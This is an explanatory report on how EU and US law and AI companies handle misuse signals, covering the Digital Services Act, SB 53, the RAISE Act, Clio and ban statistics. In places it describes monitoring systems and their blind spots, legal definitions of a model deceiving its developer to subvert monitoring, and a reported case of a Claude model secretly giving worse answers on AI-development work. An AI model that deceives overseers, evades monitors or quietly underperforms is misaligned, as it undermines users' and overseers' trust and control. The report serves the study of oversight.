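In *Taamneh*, the victim's family could not identify any duty requiring a communications service to cut off customers who used it to break the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) creates such a duty by requiring online platforms to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal material. It also requires the largest services to assess and reduce the overall harm people do through them, even if the services can't identify any individual offender. The Act has applied in full since February 17, 2024, according to Busch's *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*.

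The EU's Digital Services Act covers intermediary services, which transmit or store information that their users provide. A hosting service stores this information, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads it to the public. If a platform or search engine has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the European Commission can designate it as "very large", which gives it extra duties.

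| Article | Trigger | What the company must do | Who it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Knowledge of particular illegal content | Remove it quickly or lose a defense against liability | Hosting services |
| 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Tell the police promptly | Hosting services |
| 23 | A user who frequently posts manifestly illegal content | Warn the user, then suspend them for a time | Online platforms |
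| 34 and 35 | Serious risks from the service or its use | Assess them at least once a year and reduce them | Very large platforms and search engines |

### Knowledge of particular content

Article 6 resembles the US copyright safe harbor for hosts, but it applies to every kind of illegal content, including fraud and hate speech. A hosting service is not liable for what a user stores if it has no actual knowledge that the material is illegal. If someone sues for damages, the service must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows or becomes aware, it keeps the defense only if it acts quickly.

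Under Article 16, a notice gives the service knowledge if a diligent provider could see from it that the item is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". Services must make it easy to include the item's exact location, such as a web address, in a notice. Coca-Cola's complaint about 82 bars would probably have failed this test too, because it didn't name them.

The EU's Digital Services Act also addresses aggregate signals directly. A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) explains that a provider does not gain knowledge solely by being aware "in a general sense" that people also store illegal content on its service. Article 8 prohibits imposing a general obligation on providers to monitor what they store or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still order monitoring in a specific case.

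In the American cases, a company that monitored its users could weaken its own legal position. Article 7 partly fixes this, because a provider does not lose the defense solely for searching for illegal content in good faith and with care. But what it finds still counts as knowledge, so a provider that discovers a fraudulent page has to remove it to keep the defense.

### What a diligent operator should notice

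Article 6 carries over a defense from a 2000 EU directive, which the EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted in two important cases. One was *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), decided a year after eBay beat Tiffany in the Second Circuit. L'Oréal had sued eBay in England over listings for counterfeit cosmetics, free testers and products it had never put on sale in Europe.

The Court held that eBay would lose the defense if it knew of facts from which "a diligent economic operator" should have realized that particular offers were unlawful, and then failed to act. This standard is a form of constructive knowledge. A company could learn such facts from its own investigation or from a complaint, although a vague or unsupported complaint might not be enough. If L'Oréal has reported a seller for fake perfume and eBay's staff then see that seller list 200 more bottles at a tenth of the normal price,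 a court could ask whether a careful company would have realized that the new offers were unlawful too.

eBay would also lose the defense if it took an "active role" that gave it knowledge of the offers or control over them, for example by helping sellers improve their presentation or by promoting them. A company that only stores listings and answers general questions about its service keeps the defense.

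If a marketplace doesn't suspend an infringing seller itself, the ruling also lets a court order it to do so, to stop that seller from infringing the same trademarks again. The court can also order measures that make commercial sellers easier to identify, which helps with people who return under new names. But it can't order the marketplace to monitor all its customers' data.

The other case, *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), combined two German lawsuits. The music producer Frank Peterson sued over recordings by the singer Sarah Brightman, which reappeared on YouTube soon after the company blocked them. The publisher Elsevier sued Cyando, which ran a file-sharing service called Uploaded, over medical textbooks. Elsevier's side said more than 90% of Uploaded's content was illegal, while Cyando said about 1% of the files people opened were.

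The Court held that a platform loses the hosting defense only if it knows of specific illegal acts by its users. Knowing in general that people share pirated works there is not enough, and neither is indexing uploads, offering a search function or recommending videos. The Digital Services Act now repeats this point almost word for word.

However, general knowledge did matter to whether the platforms infringed copyright by communicating the works to the public. The Court held that a platform could infringe in this way if it knew, or ought to have known, in a general way that its users were sharing works illegally and it failed to adopt the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. Under this part of the ruling, an aggregate signal does create an obligation, which the company can meet without identifying anyone. YouTube's reporting button and its software for recognizing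 copyrighted recordings counted in its favor. An American court applying *Cox* would reach a very different result. But the European holding is limited to copyright, and the EU has since adopted separate rules for large sites that share users' uploads.

The Court set another limit on the hosting defense in *Russmedia* (2025), where an anonymous advertisement on a Romanian marketplace had falsely offered a woman's sexual services. It held that the marketplace could not use the defense to escape data protection law, because it should have checked such advertisements before publishing them.

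### Threats to life and repeat offenders

Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" that someone has committed, is committing or is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. The service doesn't need proof, and it must hand over all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which EU country is concerned, it reports to the police where it is based, to the EU police agency Europol, or to both.

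This duty starts when the company becomes aware of the information, and under Article 8 the company has no general duty to look for it. An aggregate signal would rarely be enough. A company that estimates that 50 of its million users are planning violence has reason to suspect that crimes are likely, but it has no suspect, victim or location to report. The duty is more likely to apply after a classifier flags one conversation and a reviewer reads it. It is unclear from the wording whether the company is "aware" when only the classifier has processed the conversation. With 8.3% precision, as in the earlier example, automatic reports would mostly concern innocent people.

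Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", meaning content that a layperson could see was illegal without real analysis. The platform must warn the user first, and the suspension lasts for a reasonable period, so the Act does not require a permanent ban. Platforms may set stricter rules for serious crimes such as sharing child sexual abuse material. They must also suspend processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones.

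The platform has to judge each case on at least four criteria:

- the absolute number of illegal items within a given period
- their share of everything the user posted in that period
- how serious the misuse and its consequences are
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

Considering both the number and the share of illegal items avoids the problem with Mexico's list of gun dealers. A business account with 200 illegal items out of 100,000 may just have a few bad customers, whereas an individual with 40 out of 50 seems to use the account mainly to break the law.

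The Act defines a user as a person or organization, not an account, so a suspended user who opens a second account is still the same user under Article 23, if the platform can tell. But platforms only have to consider circumstances "apparent from the information available" to them, which is a much narrower duty than identifying every user.

Unlike the American repeat-infringer rule, Article 23 imposes a duty that regulators can enforce with fines, even if no one has sued the platform. It also protects users more, because the platform must explain a suspension and let users challenge it for free.

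### Risks from the service as a whole

Articles 34 and 35 impose duties based on aggregate signals. Very large platforms and search engines must assess the "systemic risks" in the EU that come from their design or use. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children and mental well-being. They must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also consider deliberate manipulation, including fake accounts and "automated exploitation of the service".

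The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Act's options include changing the product's design, testing algorithms, improving content moderation and strengthening internal processes for detecting systemic risk. A company can do most of this without knowing who is responsible for the misuse. For example, if a random sample shows a rise in fraud, the company could make the feature the fraudsters rely on slower or harder to use.

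The Act imposes the kind of "amorphous obligation" that Judge Cabranes rejected in *Viacom*, but it doesn't leave a jury to decide afterwards what a company should have done. The company writes the assessment, keeps the supporting documents for at least three years and pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The Commission can issue guidelines and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

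Each company makes the first judgment about its own risks, and this is the weak point. A company that samples only English-language conversations may miss a surge of fraud in Romanian and honestly report a low risk. The Act addresses this example by requiring assessments to consider regional and linguistic differences, but outsiders may struggle to notice subtler gaps in a company's measurements.

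Articles 34 and 35 don't directly require a company to find the accounts behind a bad statistic, though it could reasonably choose to investigate them as one of its measures. Article 8 prevents regulators from turning Article 35 into a general duty to monitor everyone. They could more easily object if a company ignored a small, well-defined group of suspicious accounts that it had already detected.

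### Which duties apply to ChatGPT

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in this top tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so in early December 2026 it is still preparing its first risk assessment under Article 34.

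It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT that assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT has a reported 159.1 million search users in the EU, but that many conversations don't involve a web search. They suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 requires companies to consider. That is plausible when the same model chooses, ranks and summarizes web pages, but less obvious when ChatGPT writes a phishing email without searching.

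Article 23 applies only to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Euronext explains that Reddit and Roblox qualify as platforms because their users can spread information to others. Private conversations with a chatbot do not make it a platform under the Act, because a platform must make users' material available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A public gallery of user-made chatbots might qualify, unless the gallery is only a minor feature. Oddly, OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's overall risks but probably has no duty under the Act to suspend someone who repeatedly misuses it in private.

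Articles 6 and 18 apply to a chatbot only if it counts as a hosting service, which under the Act means storing information that users provide. ChatGPT seems to do this when it stores users' prompts, files and conversation histories, but it also writes the answers. A court might therefore treat an uploaded photograph as hosted content and the model's reply as OpenAI's own. Article 6 would then give OpenAI no defense for the reply, while Article 18 could still require it to report a threat that a user typed and ChatGPT stored. The designation as a search engine does not decide this, because the Act classifies services case by case according to their technical functions.

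A chatbot that the Commission hasn't designated has no duties under Articles 34 and 35, however much misuse its provider's statistics reveal.

### Drug distributors and unusual orders

Under a US federal regulation dating from 1971, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), statistics about a customer can trigger a duty. Drug distributors must "design and operate a system" that reveals suspicious orders of controlled substances, like the ones Direct Sales filled for Dr. Tate, and must report such orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) when they discover them. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that deviate substantially from a normal pattern.

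The signal is again account-level, but the distributor needs data about normal orders to recognize an abnormal one. Its duty applies even if it doesn't know that anyone committed a crime. It also can't defend itself by saying it never looked, because the regulation requires it to build a system to detect such orders.

The DEA later held, in a 2007 decision against a distributor called Southwood, that reporting a suspicious order was not enough and that a company must not ship one unless it first investigates and resolves the suspicion. The same year, the DEA warned that distributors could not satisfy the rule by sending a monthly list of unusually large purchases after the drugs had shipped.

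In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a company's own detection system became evidence against it. Masters, a drug distributor in Ohio, had software that held unusual orders for review. Its staff released many of them without resolving the suspicion or telling the DEA, and edited or deleted others. The DEA revoked the company's registration, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision. The court rejected Masters' argument that a hold did not in itself make an order suspicious, because the software applied essentially the same criteria as the regulation. Masters therefore had to report a held order unless it investigated and found a legitimate explanation.

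The largest companies mostly settled. McKesson agreed to pay $150 million in 2017, after the government alleged that its Colorado warehouse had filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances over about five years and reported 16 of them as suspicious. McKesson had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar failures. The opioid epidemic grew throughout this period, so the rule didn't prevent it on its own. Weak enforcement may be more to blame than the rule itself, because the fines were small for a company of McKesson's size.

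A distributor also sees only its own sales. A pharmacy that buys from five distributors can keep each order within a normal range, much as one actor can spread misuse over many accounts. In 2018 Congress addressed this by requiring the DEA to tell distributors how many suppliers each pharmacy has and the total quantity of opioids it receives.

A similar rule for AI providers might require them to detect accounts whose use is far outside the normal range, and to stop serving those accounts until someone has investigated. This would be harder to apply than the drug rule, because distributors sell to licensed businesses and can count tablets, while a chatbot has millions of customers whose unusual use is mostly innocent. Even with drugs, pharmacists have complained that distributors' strict limits left them unable to fill valid prescriptions.

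### What California counts as an incident

The American AI statutes are much narrower. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also have done at least one of the following:

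- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents": harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control that kills or injures someone, tampering with or theft of model weights that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring. The last kind requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

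The table applies these definitions to several cases.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? |
| --- | --- |
| A sample shows that 0.1% of accounts write phishing emails | No |
| One user asks for help planning a murder | No |
| A user releases a pathogen with the model's expert-level help and kills 60 people | Yes |
| 10,000 unconnected users each steal $200,000 with the model's help | No |
| Someone steals the model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No |
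| The model deceives its developer outside a test, materially raising catastrophic risk | Yes |

The 10,000 thefts total $2 billion, twice the threshold, but unconnected thefts are not a single incident. If one actor ran all the accounts as a coordinated attack, the developer would find it harder to argue that each theft was separate. But theft counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the developer could still point out that a person directed the model. A pattern of user misuse is therefore reportable only in extreme cases, and usually only after the harm is done.

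SB 53 leaves an even larger gap in the case of the planned murder. It gives developers 15 days after discovery to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, such as a pathogen that is still spreading, so it does not cover a user's plan to shoot someone. Legislators proposed new reporting duties after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

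### How New York narrowed its definition

The original version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering misuse. National Law Review lists "unauthorized use of a frontier model" among that version's safety incidents, though the law counted such use only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer that found hundreds of accounts extracting weapons instructions might therefore have had to report the pattern before anyone was hurt. But it could have argued that "unauthorized use" meant access by intruders, not by customers who broke its terms.

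Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026. It repeals and replaces the original article and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that the new version aligns some key definitions with California's but requires reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same 24-hour deadline as California's for imminent danger. New York will receive reports much sooner than California, but about essentially the same rare events.

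California exempts the reports from its public records law, so the public will learn little about individual incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must instead publish anonymized, aggregated information every year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets the first deadline at January 1, 2027. If developers report only a few incidents, these summaries will give the state little idea of how often people misuse AI.

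### When a published framework becomes binding

The frameworks may affect everyday monitoring more than the incident reports do. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer that promises in its framework to monitor accounts for attempts to make biological weapons and ban the users responsible breaks the law if it stops doing so. This makes a voluntary policy on account-level signals a legal duty, although the developer can change the policy by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

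A framework must also cover how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, which makes it harder for a large developer to avoid the 15-day deadline by never looking for them. The requirement is still far weaker than the one on drug distributors, because the developer designs its own method and needs to look only for catastrophes. A developer could publish a thorough framework, follow it exactly and have no duty under SB 53 to act on the 1,000 accounts writing phishing emails.

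## How Anthropic and OpenAI act on misuse signals

The California and New York statutes leave most everyday misuse to each company's own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly describe the steps from an automatic flag to a ban or a call to the police, but they give very few numbers.

### From a flag to a ban

At OpenAI, software is usually the first to flag possible misuse. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known illegal images. The company also takes reports from users and outsiders.

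OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff review flagged activity. They read it together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can then dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

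OpenAI is less clear about how often a person reviews flagged conversations. In April 2026 it wrote that trained staff assess them, but on a May 2026 page it said only that the team "may review" them. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, experts review potential child sexual abuse only after a classifier flags it.

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that each look for one type of violation during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the first response often affects only the answer. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and can respond with a warning or, in severe cases, a ban.

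A separate team investigates the most serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the investigators use leads from detection tools, partners and public sources to work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the actor is. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers and share some of them with governments and other companies.

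The table gives the published threshold for each step.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic flag | Possible violation, with no score given | Possible violation, with no score given |
| Human review | A flag | No general trigger given |
| Warning | Content that may break its policies | Prompts that Anthropic believes break its policy |
| Ban | "Egregious behavior", with zero tolerance for using its tools to assist violence | Repeated violations, severe cases, an unsupported location or a breach of terms |
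| Appeal | The user thinks OpenAI made a mistake | The user thinks the ban was wrong |
| Child-protection report | Apparent child sexual abuse material | Child sexual abuse material, or signs of grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor |
| Police or government | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, a test OpenAI revised after the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Threat findings "when relevant" |

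The phrase "egregious behavior" comes from OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, which describes bans as rare and warnings or blocked answers as the usual response. OpenAI also considers legal requirements, how severe the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before when it chooses a penalty. It doesn't explain how much each factor counts.

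Anthropic comes closest to saying that it uses a numerical threshold. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* links warnings for API customers to "thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole API account. Anthropic doesn't give the thresholds there or explain whether they are based on the number of violations or on violations as a share of the customer's traffic. A simple count would penalize apps with many users. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by requiring platforms to consider both the number and the share.

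Companies have a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since a scammer who knows that the tenth violation brings a ban can stop at nine. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company followed its own rule. A company could reduce this problem by showing the thresholds to an independent auditor.

### How Clio finds patterns

A classifier looks for kinds of harm that its developers anticipated, and it often judges one exchange at a time. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system in which Claude models do nearly all the reading. The ordinary version, which Anthropic used for research, worked as follows:

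1. A model summarized each conversation, for example as "fix a bug in a payroll program", and left out private details.
2. Another model turned each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then grouped the summaries that were close together.
3. Clio discarded groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model read a sample from each remaining group and wrote a title and short description, again without private details.
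5. A final model checked the descriptions and removed any group that still revealed private information.

Clio then arranged the groups under broader headings so that staff could browse them. Each group had to include a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations, because 300 conversations from one account could reveal a single person's habits. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is a weak reason for a provider not to look.

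Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 ordinary chats to the correct one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. For 19,488 chats about harmful subjects, it chose the correct one of 18 topics 84% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to the test data, because Claude was reluctant to write convincing harmful conversations. In a separate check of 200 real conversations, human raters found 96% of Clio's summaries accurate.

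These tests measured whether Clio correctly identified the topics of conversations, but not what share of the accounts in a suspicious group were actually involved in misuse, which a company would need to know before banning those accounts.

### When staff can trace a group to accounts

One version of Clio hides users' identities, so Anthropic could not use it to ban anyone and ran another version for safety work. The safety version had no minimum group sizes or final privacy check, and its results could be linked to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms this link and states that only a small number of authorized staff have access.

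According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the trust and safety team could search groups of conversations for likely violations, such as a group titled "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails", and identify accounts for further review. Designated reviewers could read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on a group alone. It also excluded certain accounts from the analysis, including those of trusted organizations whose data it had agreed not to keep.

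In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that someone was coordinating the accounts to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they were acting together. Investigators also found accounts reselling access to Claude.

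In the first two cases, the coordination between accounts was itself the offense or made the offense serious enough for a ban. A reviewer who read only one account would have missed it, so the aggregate signal provided evidence of the offense as well as showing the company where to search.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning 500,000 conversations were, and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. Across groups of conversations, the ratings and flags broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged people improving their résumés, programmers asking about security, and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing sword damage. They missed some sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive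 themes.

A model supplied the answers counted as correct in this comparison, so some of the apparent classifier errors may have been the model's own. On a sample of 200 conversations, its ratings matched human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84.

Clio's main weakness is that it needs many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If a person planned an attack alone, their conversations would probably not form a group, so a provider that relied only on this kind of monitoring would miss some of the most dangerous users.

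### From many users to one

Anthropic addressed part of this gap with a method that summarizes what a single user has been doing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described the method in February 2025, after Anthropic had released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference might become clear only after several hundred clicks.

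The system briefly summarizes each interaction, then combines the summaries, typically from one user, into a report that describes the overall pattern, rates its potential harm and cites particular interactions. A reviewer who agrees that the report suggests a violation then reads the cited prompts and a random sample of others. The random sample is a useful safeguard because the model selects citations that support its own conclusion.

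Human raters judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues also compared the harm ratings for whole users with human judgments, but they published no precision figure for those ratings. They report that the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which a narrow classifier might have missed, even though its instructions didn't cover that exact case.

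Anthropic still uses Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026 and opened to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The groups designed their own studies and received only aggregate results. This access lets them study how people use Claude, but not check whether Anthropic banned the right accounts.

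### An account whose owner is a victim

An account can show real signs of misuse even when its owner has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters (labeled GTG-50014), a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. During their break-ins, they obtained one target's API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a model on a customer's account, from the target's software suppliers.

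An attacker used one of the stolen keys for roughly three weeks. In that time the attacker broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One member of the group also kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards, which was disguised as a French police site.

A reviewer reading these requests would see strong evidence of a crime, but the customer named on the account was a victim of the same group. Banning the customer would stop the attacker but also shut down whatever the customer had built on Claude. Canceling the stolen key would stop this misuse just as well and let the customer continue with a new key. Strong evidence about an account can therefore justify stopping the activity at once, even when the provider doesn't yet know who is responsible.

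Rules about repeated violations work poorly in such cases, because a provider that adds up violations across an API account counts the attacker's requests against the owner. Comparing the account's activity with its own past would be more informative. If a retailer's customer-service bot suddenly starts scanning other companies' networks, someone else is probably controlling it. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes relative to typical use. It can also put an organization on hold for unusual activity while the members' own accounts stay in good standing, and a member can ask for a review. A hold is a better first response to suspected theft than a permanent ban.

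### Bans and appeals

*System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
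| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. It may reflect more users, more misuse, better detection or a few actors opening accounts in bulk. The total also combines phishing with lesser matters such as using Claude in an unsupported country. In August 2025 Anthropic said it enforced against violations of its usage policy, while the 2026 editions also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so the periods may not be fully comparable.

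In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, equal to 10.6% of the number of appeals, up from 1,700, or about 3.3%, in the previous six months. The number of bans also rose sharply. The higher reversal rate could mean that a new detection system made more mistakes, or that reviewers became more willing to correct them.

These figures don't establish the rate of wrongful bans. The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of all bans, but that would be the true rate only if everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were mistaken. That estimate is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than people running large numbers of fake accounts. But the true number could also be higher, since reviewers can uphold wrongful bans.

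Anthropic could get a much better estimate of the share of bans that are wrong by drawing 1,000 bans at random and giving them to reviewers who had no part in the original decisions. If 2% of bans were wrong, the sample would usually come within about one percentage point of the true figure. The reviewers would make some mistakes too, but the estimate would no longer depend on who chose to appeal. Anthropic would need a second sample, of accounts it did not ban, to estimate how much misuse it misses.

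OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no overall total for bans or appeals, although OpenAI's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act cover some account terminations. OpenAI's systems have banned innocent users. According to Pingoru (2026), a site that copies companies' status logs, OpenAI admitted on June 5, 2026 that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. OpenAI restored access the same day.

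A dispute on OpenAI's user forum suggests that appealing a ban early can leave someone worse off than waiting. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a user complained that people who had waited got their accounts back, while those who had appealed early and lost stayed banned. An OpenAI representative replied that the user's ban came a day before a mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed it manually, but confirmed that support staff could not reopen a final decision. Outsiders can't tell who was right about this ban, but a company that discovers a fault in its detection system should recheck the appeals it rejected while the fault was active.

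### Reports to child-protection bodies and police

US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, though it doesn't require them to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Anthropic made 15,079. Hash-matching, which detects images already identified as illegal, produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, or 84%, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. A hash match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag on a conversation.

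These figures count reports, not offenders. OpenAI says that it may send several reports about the same user or image and that its total includes follow-up reports. OpenAI's larger total doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT attracts more abuse per user, because the companies differ in size, products and detection methods.

Much less is public about the companies' reports to the police. OpenAI's transparency page lists 28 emergency requests, 146 requests for content and 620 requests for other data in the first half of 2026, but all of these came from governments. Neither company's transparency page includes the number of times the company contacted the police on its own initiative. Without that number and some information about what the police found, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold for a referral is too high or too low.

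### Measures that need no suspect

Banning a user does not undo what they have already built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to develop a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on other AI models on local computers, so closing the consultant's Claude account did not affect it.

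Blocking a type of request for everyone can stop harmful help before anyone receives it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that check users' requests and Claude's answers, mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow, such as college chemistry homework. An honest chemist who is blocked by mistake loses one answer but keeps their account.

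A provider can also send a risky request to a weaker model. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did this with flagged cybersecurity and biology requests and told the user. But for some work on developing AI models, it gave deliberately worse answers without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy after researchers objected. Hidden measures are harder for misusers to work around, but honest users can't contest a restriction they don't know about.

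Anthropic requires identity checks for some capabilities. A provider that demands ID from everyone who wants a sensitive capability doesn't have to suspect any of them first. The check makes it harder for one actor to run 40 accounts, since the actor would need 40 usable identities. But it excludes people who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. It would also do little about stolen keys, because a thief who takes a verified customer's key can use the capabilities that customer was verified for.

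### The privacy objection

Closer monitoring means collecting and analyzing the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Those conversations can be very personal. When Anthropic checked 5,000 conversations for the Clio study, about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users will find such a system invasive even if it works as intended.

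The companies' first answer is to limit what people can see. OpenAI restricts its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, and Anthropic's research staff see only descriptions of groups. In the same Clio test, private information fell to about 1.5% after the summaries and to none in the final descriptions. A model checked for private information, but it had scored 98% on a separate set of test examples.

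*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an outsider could sometimes recover private medical details from summaries produced by a local copy of Clio. An outside audit for Anthropic's 2026 research pilot did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

Business customers have objected to storage as well. Anthropic's decision to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days caused trouble for banks, hospitals and law firms, which often have strict rules on who may hold or read their records. Anthropic replied in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it needs stored data to connect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. It gave stolen credentials as an example of misuse that is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior.

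Anthropic announced a compromise in September 2026, after consulting more than 100 customers. An organization can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of that data and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The company planned to roll this out in phases from the fall of 2026, and let eligible customers use two of its newest models without data retention in the meantime.

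This arrangement works well in a case like the stolen key, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It also works against a rogue employee. It works badly if the customer is the wrongdoer, because the warning then goes to the people misusing the model. Anthropic plans to offer the system to large, established organizations, where wrongdoers are presumably rare among the customers, but a criminal could still set up a respectable-looking company.

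It also makes it harder to say what Anthropic knows, because its software may detect an attack that no employee hears about. As with agreements to retain no data, this is probably not willful blindness, especially since someone does receive the warning. It might be willful blindness if Anthropic already suspected a particular customer and still left the investigation to them.

Individual subscribers don't get this option. Their conversations stay on the provider's computers, and their privacy depends on the provider following its own rules about who may read them.

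## Research on tracing a pattern to the accounts behind it

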